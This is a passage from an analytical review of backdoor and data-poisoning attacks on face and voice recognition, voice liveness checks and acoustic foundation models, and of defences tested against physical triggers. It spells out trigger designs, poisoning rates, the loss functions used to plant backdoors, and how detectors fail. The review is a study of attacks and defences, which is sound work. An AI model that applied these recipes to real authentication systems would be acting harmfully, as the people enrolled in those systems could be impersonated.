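| Le Roux and colleagues, printed patterns | Live-capture test | Not stated | Not stated | Open-set, backdoored detector | Yes |
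| Le Roux and colleagues, sticky note | Live-capture test | 10 | Two days | Open-set, backdoored embedding network | Yes |

A trigger takes up fewer pixels when the wearer stands further away, so a sticker that works at a kiosk might not work with a camera above a door. Only the lamp experiment reports success rates at different distances, and it used ten pairs of people. Xue and colleagues also varied distance, but they changed other conditions at the same time.

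Wenger and colleagues took photos in many kinds of light but report one average for all of them. The light also varied for the volunteers with the sticky note, but this was accidental and nobody measured it. An operator therefore can't tell from these results whether changing the lamps at the entrance would make an attack harder.

Each experiment used only one or two cameras. None of the papers reports enrolling people with one camera and testing the trigger with another, although a company might well photograph staff with an office webcam and install a different camera at the door. The two cameras would probably record a beige note's colour differently, which could weaken the attack as much as a change of lighting.

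There is least evidence on whether triggers keep working over time, because only the sticky-note experiment compares pictures from different days. A staff photo may stay in use for years, and an attacker would need a trigger that still works when he arrives. A more informative test would enrol 50 insiders with the note and ask 50 other people to try to match them after a day, a month and a year, with a clean network for comparison. No two pairs would share a person, so the pairs could be treated as independent, and a result of 70% would have an interval of 56–81%.

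## What has been found for voice, iris, fingerprint and other biometrics?

A loudspeaker can play a trigger the same way every time, so an attacker on a voice system avoids some of the trouble that light and angles caused with the sticky note. The attacker also doesn't have to turn up in person. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, name HSBC, Chase and three other financial institutions that identify callers by voice, and they tested a trigger over the telephone. (This isn't the team that attacked face recognition with a Master Key backdoor.)

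### How a system recognises a speaker

Speaker verification works much like face verification. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, cut each recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and measured the energy of every slice in 40 frequency bands. A neural network $f$ turns these measurements into an embedding. When Anna enrols with her bank, she speaks several sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the system stores their average embedding as her template:

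$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

Comparing a caller with this template is an open-set task, as with faces. Researchers usually use *speaker identification* only for the closed-set task of choosing among the speakers in the training data.

### Why Zhai and colleagues used twenty triggers

The most successful open-set backdoors in face recognition needed an accomplice who enrolled with the trigger. Zhai and colleagues wanted a voice attack that would let someone pass as any enrolled user without an accomplice, which is the voice equivalent of a Master Face.

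They first tried adding the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker. This gives the network contradictory training examples, as in the Master Face experiments. The network either did not respond to the trigger or became much worse at telling people apart.

They then gave up on matching everyone with one trigger:

1. A clean network computes an average embedding for each training speaker.
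2. A standard clustering method sorts the speakers into 20 groups with similar voices.
3. The attacker adds a different trigger to each group's data, at a poisoning rate of 15%. The triggers are faint tones, each at its own frequency.

Training pulls each tone's embedding towards the voices in its group. Anna isn't in any group, but her voice probably resembles those in one of them, so one of the 20 tones may have an embedding close enough to her template to be accepted. The attacker doesn't know which one, so they play them all in turn.

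The table gives the share of enrolled speakers for whom at least one trigger worked, with the equal error rate on ordinary speech in brackets. TIMIT contains clean studio recordings, and VoxCeleb contains speech from YouTube videos. D-vector and x-vector are two network designs.

| Network and data | Clean network's error rate | One shared trigger | Twenty triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 0% (7.7%) | 63.5% (5.3%) |
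| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 0% (4.0%) | 47.3% (4.0%) |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 99.5% (21.1%) | 52.0% (13.0%) |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 2.5% (19.7%) | 45.0% (15.7%) |

The 99.5% figure comes from a network that confuses too many people for a bank to use. Grouping the speakers reduces accuracy much less, but the success rates assume that the system allows 20 attempts. Suppose it blocks a caller after three attempts, and each vulnerable customer's account accepts exactly one of the 20 tones. Three tones chosen at random would then succeed for about $63.5\% \times 3/20 \approx 10\%$ of customers. Using more groups raised the success rate in the experiments, but it also requires more attempts.

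All the triggers were audio files, and Zhai and colleagues didn't test a defence. A system that first checks whether a recording contains speech might reject a pure tone.

### An artificial voice that resembles everyone

Guo and colleagues replaced the tones with a single spoken trigger about three seconds long. They first ran public recordings through a substitute network and found the centre $c_j$ of each speaker's embeddings. They then looked for the embedding with the smallest average distance to the $T$ centres:

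$$e_p = \arg\min_e \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\|e-c_j\|$$

A speech generator takes a recording of a sentence such as "my voice is my password", removes the speaker's identity and recreates the sentence in a voice with the embedding $e_p$. This is a kind of voice conversion. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* also cites an attack based on voice conversion, but that attack targets keyword detection rather than speaker recognition.

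The attacker inserts the artificial voice into every training speaker's data under that speaker's name. The same voice is therefore labelled as many different people, which is the contradiction that made the shared tone fail, but the artificial voice lies in the middle of all the others and so has a shorter distance to move.

Guo and colleagues prepared the attack for the telephone by degrading the copies that went into the training data. They added noise, removed frequencies outside the telephone range of 300–3,400 Hz and reduced each sound sample to 6 bits. During the attack they played the clean version, which the telephone line then degraded.

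They poisoned 53 networks of six types and tried to impersonate 310 people whose voices were not in the training data. (The paper's total of 16,430 targets counts each person once per network.) The table gives success rates for trigger files at a poisoning rate of 15%, again with equal error rates in brackets. The two poisoned columns differ in the loss function the unsuspecting developer uses. One compares a recording with the average of a speaker's other recordings, and the other trains an ordinary classifier.

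| Network | Clean | Poisoned, comparison loss | Poisoned, classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% (4.8%) | 100% (5.7%) | 100% (10.6%) |
| Vgg-M | 52.2% (9.4%) | 87.5% (8.5%) | 100% (11.2%) |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% (6.4%) | 78.3% (8.7%) | 75.5% (9.3%) |
| ResNet-34 | 0% (7.8%) | 72.4% (6.8%) | 74.1% (9.1%) |
| AERT | 0% (11.3%) | 77.8% (7.5%) | 72.1% (16.6%) |
| ECAPA | 64.1% (5.6%) | 79.6% (9.6%) | 70.7% (12.4%) |

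The artificial voice fooled two of the clean networks more than half the time. Poisoning ECAPA raised the attack's success rate by only 7 to 16 percentage points, so most of the successful attacks on it would work without a backdoor.

The attack also needs a lot of control over the data. With D-Vector, it failed completely when the poisoning rate fell below 9% or when fewer than 75% of the speakers had poisoned recordings. ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the trigger about 40% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. The attack's success rate against Vgg-M varied between 43% and 87.5% as the poisoning rate fell, but the lower figure isn't evidence of a backdoor because the success rate on the clean network was 52.2%. An attacker who can insert recordings under most speakers' names is probably the supplier of the dataset.

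### File, loudspeaker and telephone

| Channel | How the trigger reached the network | Networks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | As a file | 6 | 70.7–100% |
| Air | From a loudspeaker to an iPhone 12, at 0.2 to 1 metre | 4 | Mostly above 80% |
| Telephone | Played into a phone during a call and captured at the other end | 6 | 80% or "over 60%" |

Over-the-air results hardly changed with distance up to one metre. Guo and colleagues didn't test longer distances, where they expected a louder trigger to distort and the victim to notice it. For the telephone, they report a consistent 80% for all six networks in one paragraph and an average above 60% in the next, and don't explain the difference. Leaving out the simulated telephone noise during poisoning made the attack noticeably weaker.

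These are real sounds, but the researchers recorded them and then fed the recordings to the networks. They had no telephone authentication service to attack, so they assumed that the network was at the receiving end of the call. The tests are therefore comparable to tests with photographed triggers rather than live-capture tests, and they included no liveness check to detect that the voice came from a loudspeaker.

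The trigger doesn't depend on a particular sentence. Networks poisoned with one sentence also responded to the artificial voice speaking three others, with a median similarity of about 0.8. Asking callers to repeat a random phrase therefore might not stop an attacker who could generate the phrase quickly enough.

### A threshold that may be too loose

An attempt counted as a success if the similarity exceeded 0.75. The geometric limit on a Master Face can be extended to templates that aren't at right angles, which shows why this fixed threshold is a problem. Let $e$ be the trigger's embedding and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ the templates, all scaled to length 1. If the trigger's average similarity to the templates is $s$, then

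$$s = e\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i \;\le\; \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\Big\|, \quad\text{so}\quad s^2 \le \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} v_i\cdot v_j$$

The right-hand side is the average similarity between templates. It includes each template's similarity to itself, but that hardly matters when $n$ is large.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues enrolled 921 people and poisoned the network with data from 500 other speakers. The trigger passed as all 921, with an average similarity of 0.92. By the formula, the average similarity between two different people's templates must have been at least about 0.85, well above the threshold of 0.75, so a typical stranger could probably have passed as Anna without any trigger.

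The low equal error rates in the main experiments don't show how often strangers would be accepted at a threshold of 0.75, because that measure uses whatever threshold makes false acceptances and false rejections equally common. An operator who retrained a network would normally adjust the threshold too. Guo and colleagues don't report how often strangers score above 0.75, or how often the trigger would succeed at a stricter threshold.

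Their comparison with the twenty-trigger attack is also doubtful. They say they reproduced it on TIMIT and on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, with success rates of 63.5% and 52.0% and error rates of 5.3% and 13.0%. Zhai and colleagues reported exactly these figures for TIMIT and VoxCeleb. Identical results on a different dataset are unlikely, so the LibriSpeech figures may have come from the earlier paper.

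### Finding the artificial voice in the training data

Guo and colleagues tested two ways to clean a poisoned dataset, both using audio files. One, *activation clustering*, looks for samples that form a separate group inside the network. It found all the poisoned recordings from the twenty-trigger attack but only 8–28% of those that used the artificial voice, which lies among the ordinary voices.

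They then designed a defence that relies on the trigger's central position. The defender averages the embeddings of the whole dataset and deletes every recording very close to that average. In a test with 50 poisoned recordings and 2,500 clean ones from 50 people, the defence removed all the poisoned recordings and no clean ones.

The defence worked very well against one known attack, but an attacker who expects it could choose a voice slightly away from the centre, and the researchers don't report testing that. The defence also can't help a bank that buys a finished network or has to judge a call as it comes in.

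Criminals may not need a backdoor, because they can clone a voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000. They deceived an employee, but the same technique can be used against voice recognition systems. Cloning requires a recording of the victim, so a backdoor triggered by an artificial voice would be most useful for attacking many customers of whom the attacker has no recordings.

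### Fifty victims in one network

Attackers can also choose the victims in advance and give each one a trigger. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used clicks from objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers. Each click lasted 220 milliseconds, and software placed it at a random point in the recording.

For each victim, the attack used a separate set of 100 or 250 other speakers, added the victim's click to 20% of their recordings and labelled those recordings as the victim's. The network was trained on VoxCeleb2, a collection with 5,994 speakers. A version trained without the poisoned recordings correctly identified 92.2% of ordinary recordings.

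| Victims | Average success rate | Lowest and highest | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | – | 92.1% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.3–90.3% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 53.8–93.8% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 53.2–93.3% | 91.6% |
| 50 | 66.0% | 50.3–93.2% | 91.1% |

These figures are for clicks as loud as the average speech in the dataset, loud enough for a person on the other end of the line to hear. In tests with varying volumes, quieter clicks worked less well, and the 50-victim average ranged from 60% to 69%.

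Fortier and colleagues also tried using the same click as the trigger for 20 victims. The network identified the speaker as the intended victim only 5.1% of the time, about what chance would give, and as one of the other 19 victims 94.7% of the time. It had learned to link the click to the 20 victims as a group, but the click didn't indicate which one was intended. This supports Zhai and colleagues' reasoning about shared triggers.

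All of that concerns speaker identification, where the victim is in the training data. For verification, Fortier and colleagues looked for a training speaker who sounded like the victim and attached the click to that speaker instead. The attack then depends on how good the lookalike is:

- With 20 training speakers fixed in advance, the closest enrolled people had similarities of 0.33–0.73, and success was mostly below 20%.
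- With the 20 most similar pairs in the whole collection, at 0.75–0.98, several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, though some still failed.

For most enrolled people, the closest match had a similarity of only 0.50–0.70, so few of them are easy victims. The most similar pairs may also be special cases. A similarity of 0.98 is so high that both sets of recordings might come from the same person, a possibility Fortier and colleagues don't discuss.

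They also report, without giving figures, that Zhai and colleagues' method of grouping speakers did not work on VoxCeleb2, which has roughly ten times as many speakers as the datasets in the original experiments. A network that must distinguish more people probably leaves less space around each trigger, which would make any attack on unknown victims harder. If so, the results on small datasets overstate the danger to a commercial product.

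The clicks were audio files in every test. Fortier and colleagues did not test any defences. None of the three studies tried an All-to-One attack, though the face results suggest it could be easier than impersonating a stranger.

### Poisoning a voice liveness check

A liveness check should reject the artificial voice because it comes from a loudspeaker. One such check, VoicePop, detects the small bursts of breath that hit a microphone when somebody close to it says a "p" or a "b". A loudspeaker reproduces these pops less consistently. VoicePop measures the low-frequency energy around each pop and uses a simple classifier to determine whether the voice is live.

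Jamdar and Belman (2026), in *Pop Goes the Verifier*, tried to poison this check so that it would accept fakes. Their earlier attack, SyntheticPop, added a 90 Hz hum to fake recordings and labelled them as real, but the hum is easy to spot because it runs through the whole recording. In the new attack, a speech synthesiser produces the recordings and adds short pops only where a speaker would make them. Both attacks poisoned 20% of the training samples. Neither uses a trigger, so they are data poisoning without a backdoor.

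Accuracy fell from 37.52% to 14.01% with SyntheticPop and to 25.66% with the new attack. The 37.52% baseline is already alarmingly low, and the separate rates for fake and real speech show that it means little. The last column gives the average of those two rates, which would be 50% for a coin toss.

| Training data | Fakes caught | Real speech accepted | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
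| Clean | 39.4% | 20.9% | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Some fakes relabelled as real | 39.0% | 21.3% | 37.2% | 30.2% |
| SyntheticPop | 4.1% | 100% | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Synthetic speech with pops | 18.3% | 89.5% | 25.7% | 53.9% |
| Synthetic speech without pops | 15.7% | 91.9% | 23.6% | 53.8% |

Before any poisoning, the check performed worse than chance, rejecting about four out of five real speakers and accepting three out of five fakes. The poisoned versions accept nearly every recording, which raises the average of their accuracy on real speakers and their accuracy on fakes to about 50%, the level of chance. Overall accuracy still falls because about 90% of the test recordings are fakes, and the poisoned versions accept nearly all of them.

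The attacks worked in the sense that they raised the share of fakes that passed from 61% to between 82% and 96%. But nobody would deploy the clean model, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a working liveness check would respond. Jamdar and Belman had a more accurate clean model, which reached 69.29% after training on the full dataset, but they used the smaller training set to save computing time and match their earlier study.

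The pops don't seem to make the attack more effective either, since plain synthetic speech lowered accuracy slightly more. Jamdar and Belman argue that pops and added noise hide the tampering from someone who looks at the sound wave. They didn't ask people to listen to the recordings, and the new recordings scored lower than plain synthetic speech on a statistical measure of similarity to human speech. The tests used only audio files. Jamdar and Belman suggest defences, such as checking where data came from, but didn't test any.

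### A siren in the background

Developers can also build voice products by adapting an *acoustic foundation model*, a large network trained on unlabelled speech. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted backdoors in two such models, HuBERT and WavLM. The attacker downloads the public model, trains it further on about 115 hours of speech and publishes the altered version.

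At that point the attacker doesn't know whether someone will use the model to transcribe speech or to recognise speakers, so there is no victim to name. The backdoor instead makes the model's output useless when a siren, a dog's bark, a flute or an oboe sounds in the background. With $o$ as the output of an inner layer for a triggered recording, the attacker minimises

$$L = \kappa\,\big(1-\cos(o, v)\big) + L_{\text{clean}}$$

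The first term pushes every triggered recording towards the same arbitrary fixed vector $v$, such as a vector of ones, whoever is speaking and whatever they say. $L_{\text{clean}}$ keeps the model useful for ordinary speech, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The backdoor survived adaptation to nine tasks. In speaker verification with HuBERT, the siren raised the backdoored model's equal error rate from 5.5% to 31.3%, but a clean model's only from 5.8% to 6.1%. The other three sounds produced error rates of 15.6–19.1%. In speaker identification, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 0.7%.

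An equal error rate doesn't show whether, at a bank's existing threshold, the siren would lock Anna out, let Ben in, or both. Since the attack pushes triggered recordings together, Ben might well match Anna if both recorded their voices with a siren in the background, which would amount to an All-to-One attack. Yun and colleagues present the attack as a way to degrade systems and don't test impersonation.

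The researchers played the siren aloud only to a model that transcribes speech. One loudspeaker played 204 recordings of speech and another played the siren, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The backdoored model got 82.7% of the words wrong, compared with 24.8% for a clean model. The siren was about as loud as the speech, which explains the clean model's high error rate, but the gap between the models is too large to come from the noise alone. Whether a siren in the room would affect speaker verification as much as a siren in a file remains untested.

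Real sirens and dogs could also set off the backdoor by accident, as hats did with the bandana backdoor. Yun and colleagues found that an attacker can avoid this with a trigger made of two sounds. In their experiment, which used sound files, a model trained on a beep followed by a bark got 81.9% of words wrong after that sequence, but at most 14.9% after either sound alone or the two in reverse order.

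They tested three defences, again with files and only on transcription:

| Defence | Words wrong with siren | Words wrong in ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 11.4% |
| Removing 60% of the model's neurons or weights | 37.3% | 23.4% |
| Deleting 40% of each recording | 99.7% | 83.2% |
| Retraining the whole model on at least 80 hours of labelled speech | Below 20% | Not stated as a single figure |

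Retraining was the only defence that largely removed the backdoor without ruining the model. It took almost 13 times as much training as usual, and Yun and colleagues point out that few tasks other than transcription have that much labelled data. A bank that adapts a foundation model to speaker verification would therefore have to determine how much retraining it needs.

### Iris, fingerprint and other traits

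Kamel and colleagues call data poisoning underexplored for sound, where researchers lack standard benchmarks. There are even fewer known examples for traits other than the face and voice. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor passed from a face network into iris classifiers, but its trigger was digital. For fingerprints, *LOPA* corrupts self-updating templates without needing a backdoor in a network.

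Palmprint systems work enough like face recognition that similar attacks are plausible. *Deep Learning in Palmprint Recognition* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how software finds the palm, locates the valleys between the fingers, cuts out a standard region and compares its features with a stored template. Several recent systems use neural networks to find the valleys. A backdoor that shifted the detected valleys could misalign the palm, much as the landmark attack tilted faces.

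The table applies this reasoning to other traits. It describes what an attacker would have to do, not actual experiments, and researchers may have tested attacks on these traits that work differently.

| Trait | What the sensor records | What a physical trigger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | A close-up of the eye, often in infrared | Show up inside the iris region, for example on a contact lens |
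| Fingerprint | The ridges of a fingertip | Leave a mark that survives processing of the ridges |
| Palmprint | Lines and ridges of the palm | Stay inside the region that the software cuts out |
| Vein | Blood vessels under the skin, in infrared | Show up in infrared, where ordinary ink may not |
| Gait | The way a person walks, often on video | Change the outline or movement, as a bag or a limp would |
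| Keystroke | The timing of key presses | Reproduce a typing rhythm |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Alter the signal that reaches the electrodes |

Keystroke recognition may be the easiest of these to attack, because a program can send keystrokes with exact timing, which would make the trigger almost identical to the one in the training data. In gait recognition, a trigger such as a coat or a bag would look different on every person and from every angle, so the attacker would face problems like those with the bandana and the sticky note.

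Kilany and Mahfouz noted that face photos are easy to obtain. The other likely reasons why research concentrates on faces and voices are inferences. A small dataset makes it hard to train an open-set recogniser worth attacking. Manufacturers often sell the sensor and the software together, which gives outsiders little to examine and may leave attackers fewer places to insert data.

A lack of shared models is a less convincing explanation, because Gao and colleagues list palmprint systems built on AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet and other general-purpose image networks. Small datasets may even increase the risk, because developers with little data have more reason to start from someone else's network.

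## Which defences have been tested against physical triggers?

Most researchers test backdoor defences on digital triggers, which are added to image files with software. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences that had only been tested on digital triggers before, using networks backdoored with real objects as triggers. They considered seven defences but excluded two that had no usable code and Fine-Pruning, which needs a set of photos that the trainer knows to be clean.

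The researchers tested the defences on their photos of ten volunteers, using every trigger object except the earrings, which had worked poorly as a trigger. They poisoned 25% of the training photos and made each volunteer the target in turn.

### How the four defences work

Suppose Anna's company trains a classifier on staff photos, and an attacker has added photos of other people wearing a bandana, labelled as Anna. The company has no specific suspicion, but it can examine the trained classifier, the training photos or the door camera's pictures.

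Neural Cleanse examines the network. For each employee $t$, it searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the network identify everybody as $t$:

$$\min_{M,T}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-M)\otimes x + M\otimes T),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|_1$$

As in the blending formula, $M$ is a mask and $T$ a pattern. The first term falls when photos with the pattern get the name $t$. The second term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For most employees, the pattern has to change a lot of the face. For Anna, the trigger should provide a shortcut, so her mask should be unusually small. The method calculates

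$$\text{anomaly score} = \frac{\text{median mask size} - \text{mask size for } t}{1.48 \times \text{median deviation}}$$

where the median deviation is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. A score above 2 counts as a backdoor. If the median mask covers 10% of the picture and the median deviation is 1 percentage point, a mask of 6% scores 2.7 and raises the alarm, while a mask of 8% scores about 1.4 and doesn't. The method therefore assumes that the trigger is much smaller than any other change that would have the same effect.

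In Activation Clustering, the company trains the network on all the training photos and records how strongly each one activates the neurons in one of the last layers. A clustering method uses these activations to split the photos under each name into two groups. If one group is small and clearly separate, the company treats it as poisoned. This assumes that photos of strangers in bandanas activate different neurons from photos of the real Anna, and that there are fewer of them.

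Spectral Signatures starts from the same kind of activations but ranks the photos instead of grouping them. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for photo $i$, $\bar h$ is the average for all photos under that name, and $v$ is the direction in which they vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The company removes a preset number of the highest-scoring photos and retrains the network. This works if the poisoned photos cause most of the variation and lie furthest from the average.

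STRIP examines each new picture at the door. It blends the picture with $N$ random clean photos, gives the blends to the network and measures how uncertain the answers are:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} p_{n,t}\log_2 p_{n,t}$$

Here $p_{n,t}$ is the probability that the network assigns to employee $t$ for blend $n$. Blending an ordinary photo of Ben with other faces should spread the probability across several employees. If all ten are equally likely, $H$ is 3.3. If a trigger keeps the probability of "Anna" at 99% in every blend, $H$ is about 0.1, and the system rejects the picture. STRIP depends on the trigger still working after blending.

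### What happened with real objects

The table shows the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged, the share of poisoned training photos that the two filters found, and the share of triggered pictures that STRIP caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
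| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

With ten target people for each object, Neural Cleanse flagged about 10 of 60 backdoored networks, six of which used the dots. The bandana's size explains its result well enough, since it covers much of the face and a mask that imitates it isn't unusually small. But the tattoos are small too, and Neural Cleanse never flagged them. Perhaps the bright dots look much the same on everyone, while a tattoo blends with the wearer's skin and gives the search a less consistent pattern to find. Wenger and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't report how often the method flags a clean face network, so some of the ten detections could be due to chance.

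STRIP did worst with the tattoos, which fits the paper's explanation that real objects become hard to see when images are blended. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, an attacker wearing the sunglasses would still get past the check 59% of the time.

Activation Clustering found about half the poisoned photos, but it also flagged 58–74% of the clean ones. In a training set of 1,000 photos, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 118 poisoned photos at the 47% rate for the sunglasses trigger, and 495 clean ones at 66%, the middle of the range. Only about 19% of the flagged photos would be poisoned, compared with 25% of a random selection. Deleting the flagged photos would help the attacker, because it would raise the poisoned share of the training set from 25% to 34%.

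Spectral Signatures found a similar share of the poisoned photos. When the researchers removed the flagged photos and retrained the network, the attack's success rate fell by less than 2%. This is unsurprising, since their attacks generally needed a poisoning rate of only 15–25%. If a filter removes 42% of the 250 poisoned photos in a set of 1,000 and no clean ones, 145 of the remaining 895 photos are poisoned, a rate of 16%. The rate is higher if the filter also removes clean photos.

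### Did the neurons overlap, or were there too many poisoned photos?

Wenger and colleagues think the two filters failed because photographed triggers activate many of the same neurons as clean photos. They measured the correlation between the two sets of activations, where 1 means identical patterns, and found values between 0.33 and 0.86. In their view, a network has already learned to represent everyday objects but not a square of random pixels.

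That is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. Any two face photos probably activate many of the same neurons, and the researchers give no corresponding figures for a digital trigger. Sunglasses had the lowest correlation in the layer nearest the output, 0.33, so they should have been the easiest object to separate. But Activation Clustering found only 47% of the poisoned photos with sunglasses, about the same share as for the other objects.

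The number of poisoned photos may have mattered more. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photos, and a poisoning rate of 25% adds about 143 photos, all under the target's name. More than three quarters of the photos filed under "Anna" would then show Anna or somebody else wearing the trigger. Activation Clustering treats the smaller group as the poisoned one, but here the smaller group is the ordinary photos of Anna. This would also explain why it flagged clean photos more often than poisoned ones.

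Spectral Signatures has the same weakness. Suppose all of Anna's clean photos lie at one point along the direction $v$, and the poisoned photos lie at a distance $d$ from it. If a share $q$ of the photos under her name is poisoned, the average is $qd$ away from the clean photos and $(1-q)d$ away from the poisoned ones. The scores are

$$s_{\text{clean}} = q^2d^2, \qquad s_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-q)^2d^2$$

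With $q = 0.77$, the clean photos score about 11 times as high as the poisoned ones, so the filter removes the clean photos first. With $q = 0.1$, the poisoned photos score 81 times as high as the clean ones. Real photos vary much more than this, which makes both differences smaller, but the filters should still work better against an attacker who poisons fewer photos.

### A second set of photographs

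In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested eight defences against an attack that uses physical triggers. Over two months, they photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, using two phone models. Their attack poisons only 10% of the target's photos and keeps every label correct.

Suppose Ben wants to pass as Anna when he wears sunglasses. The attacker has photos of him in them, but adds none to the training data. Instead, the attacker changes each pixel in some of Anna's photos by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The changes are chosen so that training on Anna's altered photos pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on photos of Ben in sunglasses labelled "Anna". If $g_{\text{poison}}$ and $g_{\text{goal}}$ are those two directions, the attacker minimises

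$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{goal}}}{\|g_{\text{poison}}\|\,\|g_{\text{goal}}\|}$$

The training photos therefore contain digital noise, and the real object appears only when Ben stands in front of the camera. In the test of defences, one volunteer passed as another in 99.7% of the photos. The table shows how four filters performed on the training data.

| Filter | Poisoned photos removed | Clean photos removed | Attack success afterwards |
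|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 62% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 73% | 20% | 99.7% |
| SCAN | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures now flagged poisoned photos several times as often as clean ones, as the argument about numbers predicts. The result doesn't cleanly confirm that argument, because the poisoned photos also differed in kind. Dao and colleagues observed that the noise visibly separates them from the clean photos inside the network.

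Only Spectral Signatures stopped the attack. SPECTRE, which was meant to improve on Spectral Signatures by estimating more robustly how clean photos vary, did worse. The percentages are consistent with a total of 37 poisoned photos, of which Spectral Signatures left in one, SPECTRE ten and Activation Clustering 14. Ten were evidently enough for the attack to succeed completely. Dao and colleagues suspect that the attack depends on a small number of especially effective photos. If so, a filter's success depends on which photos it misses as well as how many.

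However, a company shouldn't rely on the 0%, because it comes from one pair of people. The researchers also warn that the same attack can succeed in one training run and largely fail in the next when only the random starting point changes.

The other four defences check pictures at the camera, so they did face photographs of a real trigger:

| Defence | Sign of a trigger | Triggered photos caught | Ordinary photos rejected |
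|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | The answer survives blending | 0% | 6.7% |
| IBD-PSC | The answer survives changes to the network's weights | 0% | 16.7% |
| Frequency-based detection | Unnaturally fine detail in the image | 0% | 0.9% |
| Cognitive Distillation | A very small part of the picture determines the answer | 79.6% | 65.3% |

Frequency-based detection relies on sharp artefacts left by editing, which a photograph of someone wearing real sunglasses doesn't have. The other defences probably failed more because of how this particular attack works. The network identifies Ben as Anna only when the image contains both the sunglasses and features of his face, so blending his picture with other faces removes one of the two things needed to activate the backdoor. Dao and colleagues point out that these defences were built for triggers that work on anybody. That may be why STRIP caught 41% of the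 sunglasses in the earlier study and none here.

### Removing photos that resemble the trigger

In a smaller experiment, the same team also used photographed objects in the training data. The target was a volunteer who wore black glasses in most of his photos. Without poisoning, the network mistook another volunteer in sunglasses for him 26% of the time. After the researchers added 23 correctly labelled photos of the target in sunglasses, the rate rose to 62%.

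Removing the 34 photos of the target whose features were closest to those of the other volunteer in sunglasses cut the attack's success rate to 6%, well below the rate without any poisoning. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. Removing 34 of the target's photos at random left the success rate at 70%.

The filter achieved one of the better results against a physical trigger, but it needs photos of the attacker wearing the trigger, which a company wouldn't normally have until after a break-in. The company could still look for people who wear the same accessory in nearly every training photo and ask them for pictures without it, which might remove the accidental weakness as well.

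### Tracing an attack after the break-in

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed to identify which training photos caused a network's mistake. It is for a company that has a picture of the attack, the network and all its training photos. For example, the door log might show that Anna came in while she was on holiday, and the camera might have saved a picture of Ben in glasses.

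1. For each training photo, the software estimates how the network's last layer would change if the network "unlearned" that photo, meaning that it gave every name the same probability.
2. It splits the photos into two groups according to these changes.
3. It adjusts a copy of the network to unlearn one group while still recognising the rest, and gives that copy the picture of Ben.
4. If the copy is at least as sure as before that Ben is Anna, the group is innocent, and the software drops it from the search.
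5. It splits the remaining photos again and stops when it can't rule out any more.

The rule in the fourth step is

$$\ell\big(F^{-}(x_a), y_a\big) \le \ell\big(F(x_a), y_a\big)$$

where $x_a$ is the picture of Ben, $y_a$ is the name "Anna", $F$ is the original network and $F^-$ is the copy. The loss $\ell$ is low when the network is confident. If the network gave "Anna" a probability of 98%, its loss was 0.02. A copy that gives 99% has a loss of 0.01, so the group it unlearned is innocent. A copy that gives 10% has a loss of 2.3, so its group contained photos that the attack depends on.

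The method works on groups of photos because a single poisoned photo usually has very little influence. An older approach that estimates each photo's influence separately reached less than 69% precision and recall on a simple digital backdoor.

Shan and colleagues tested their method on the photos taken by Wenger and colleagues, with glasses as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%. Across 1,000 successful attacks, 99.5% of the photos the method flagged were poisoned, and it found 97.1% of the poisoned photos. The search took about two minutes on a training set of 762 photos. If about 76 of these were poisoned, the method would miss about two and wrongly flag fewer than one clean photo on average.

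The missed photos contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out lowered its success rate by 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photos lowered it by 1.02%.

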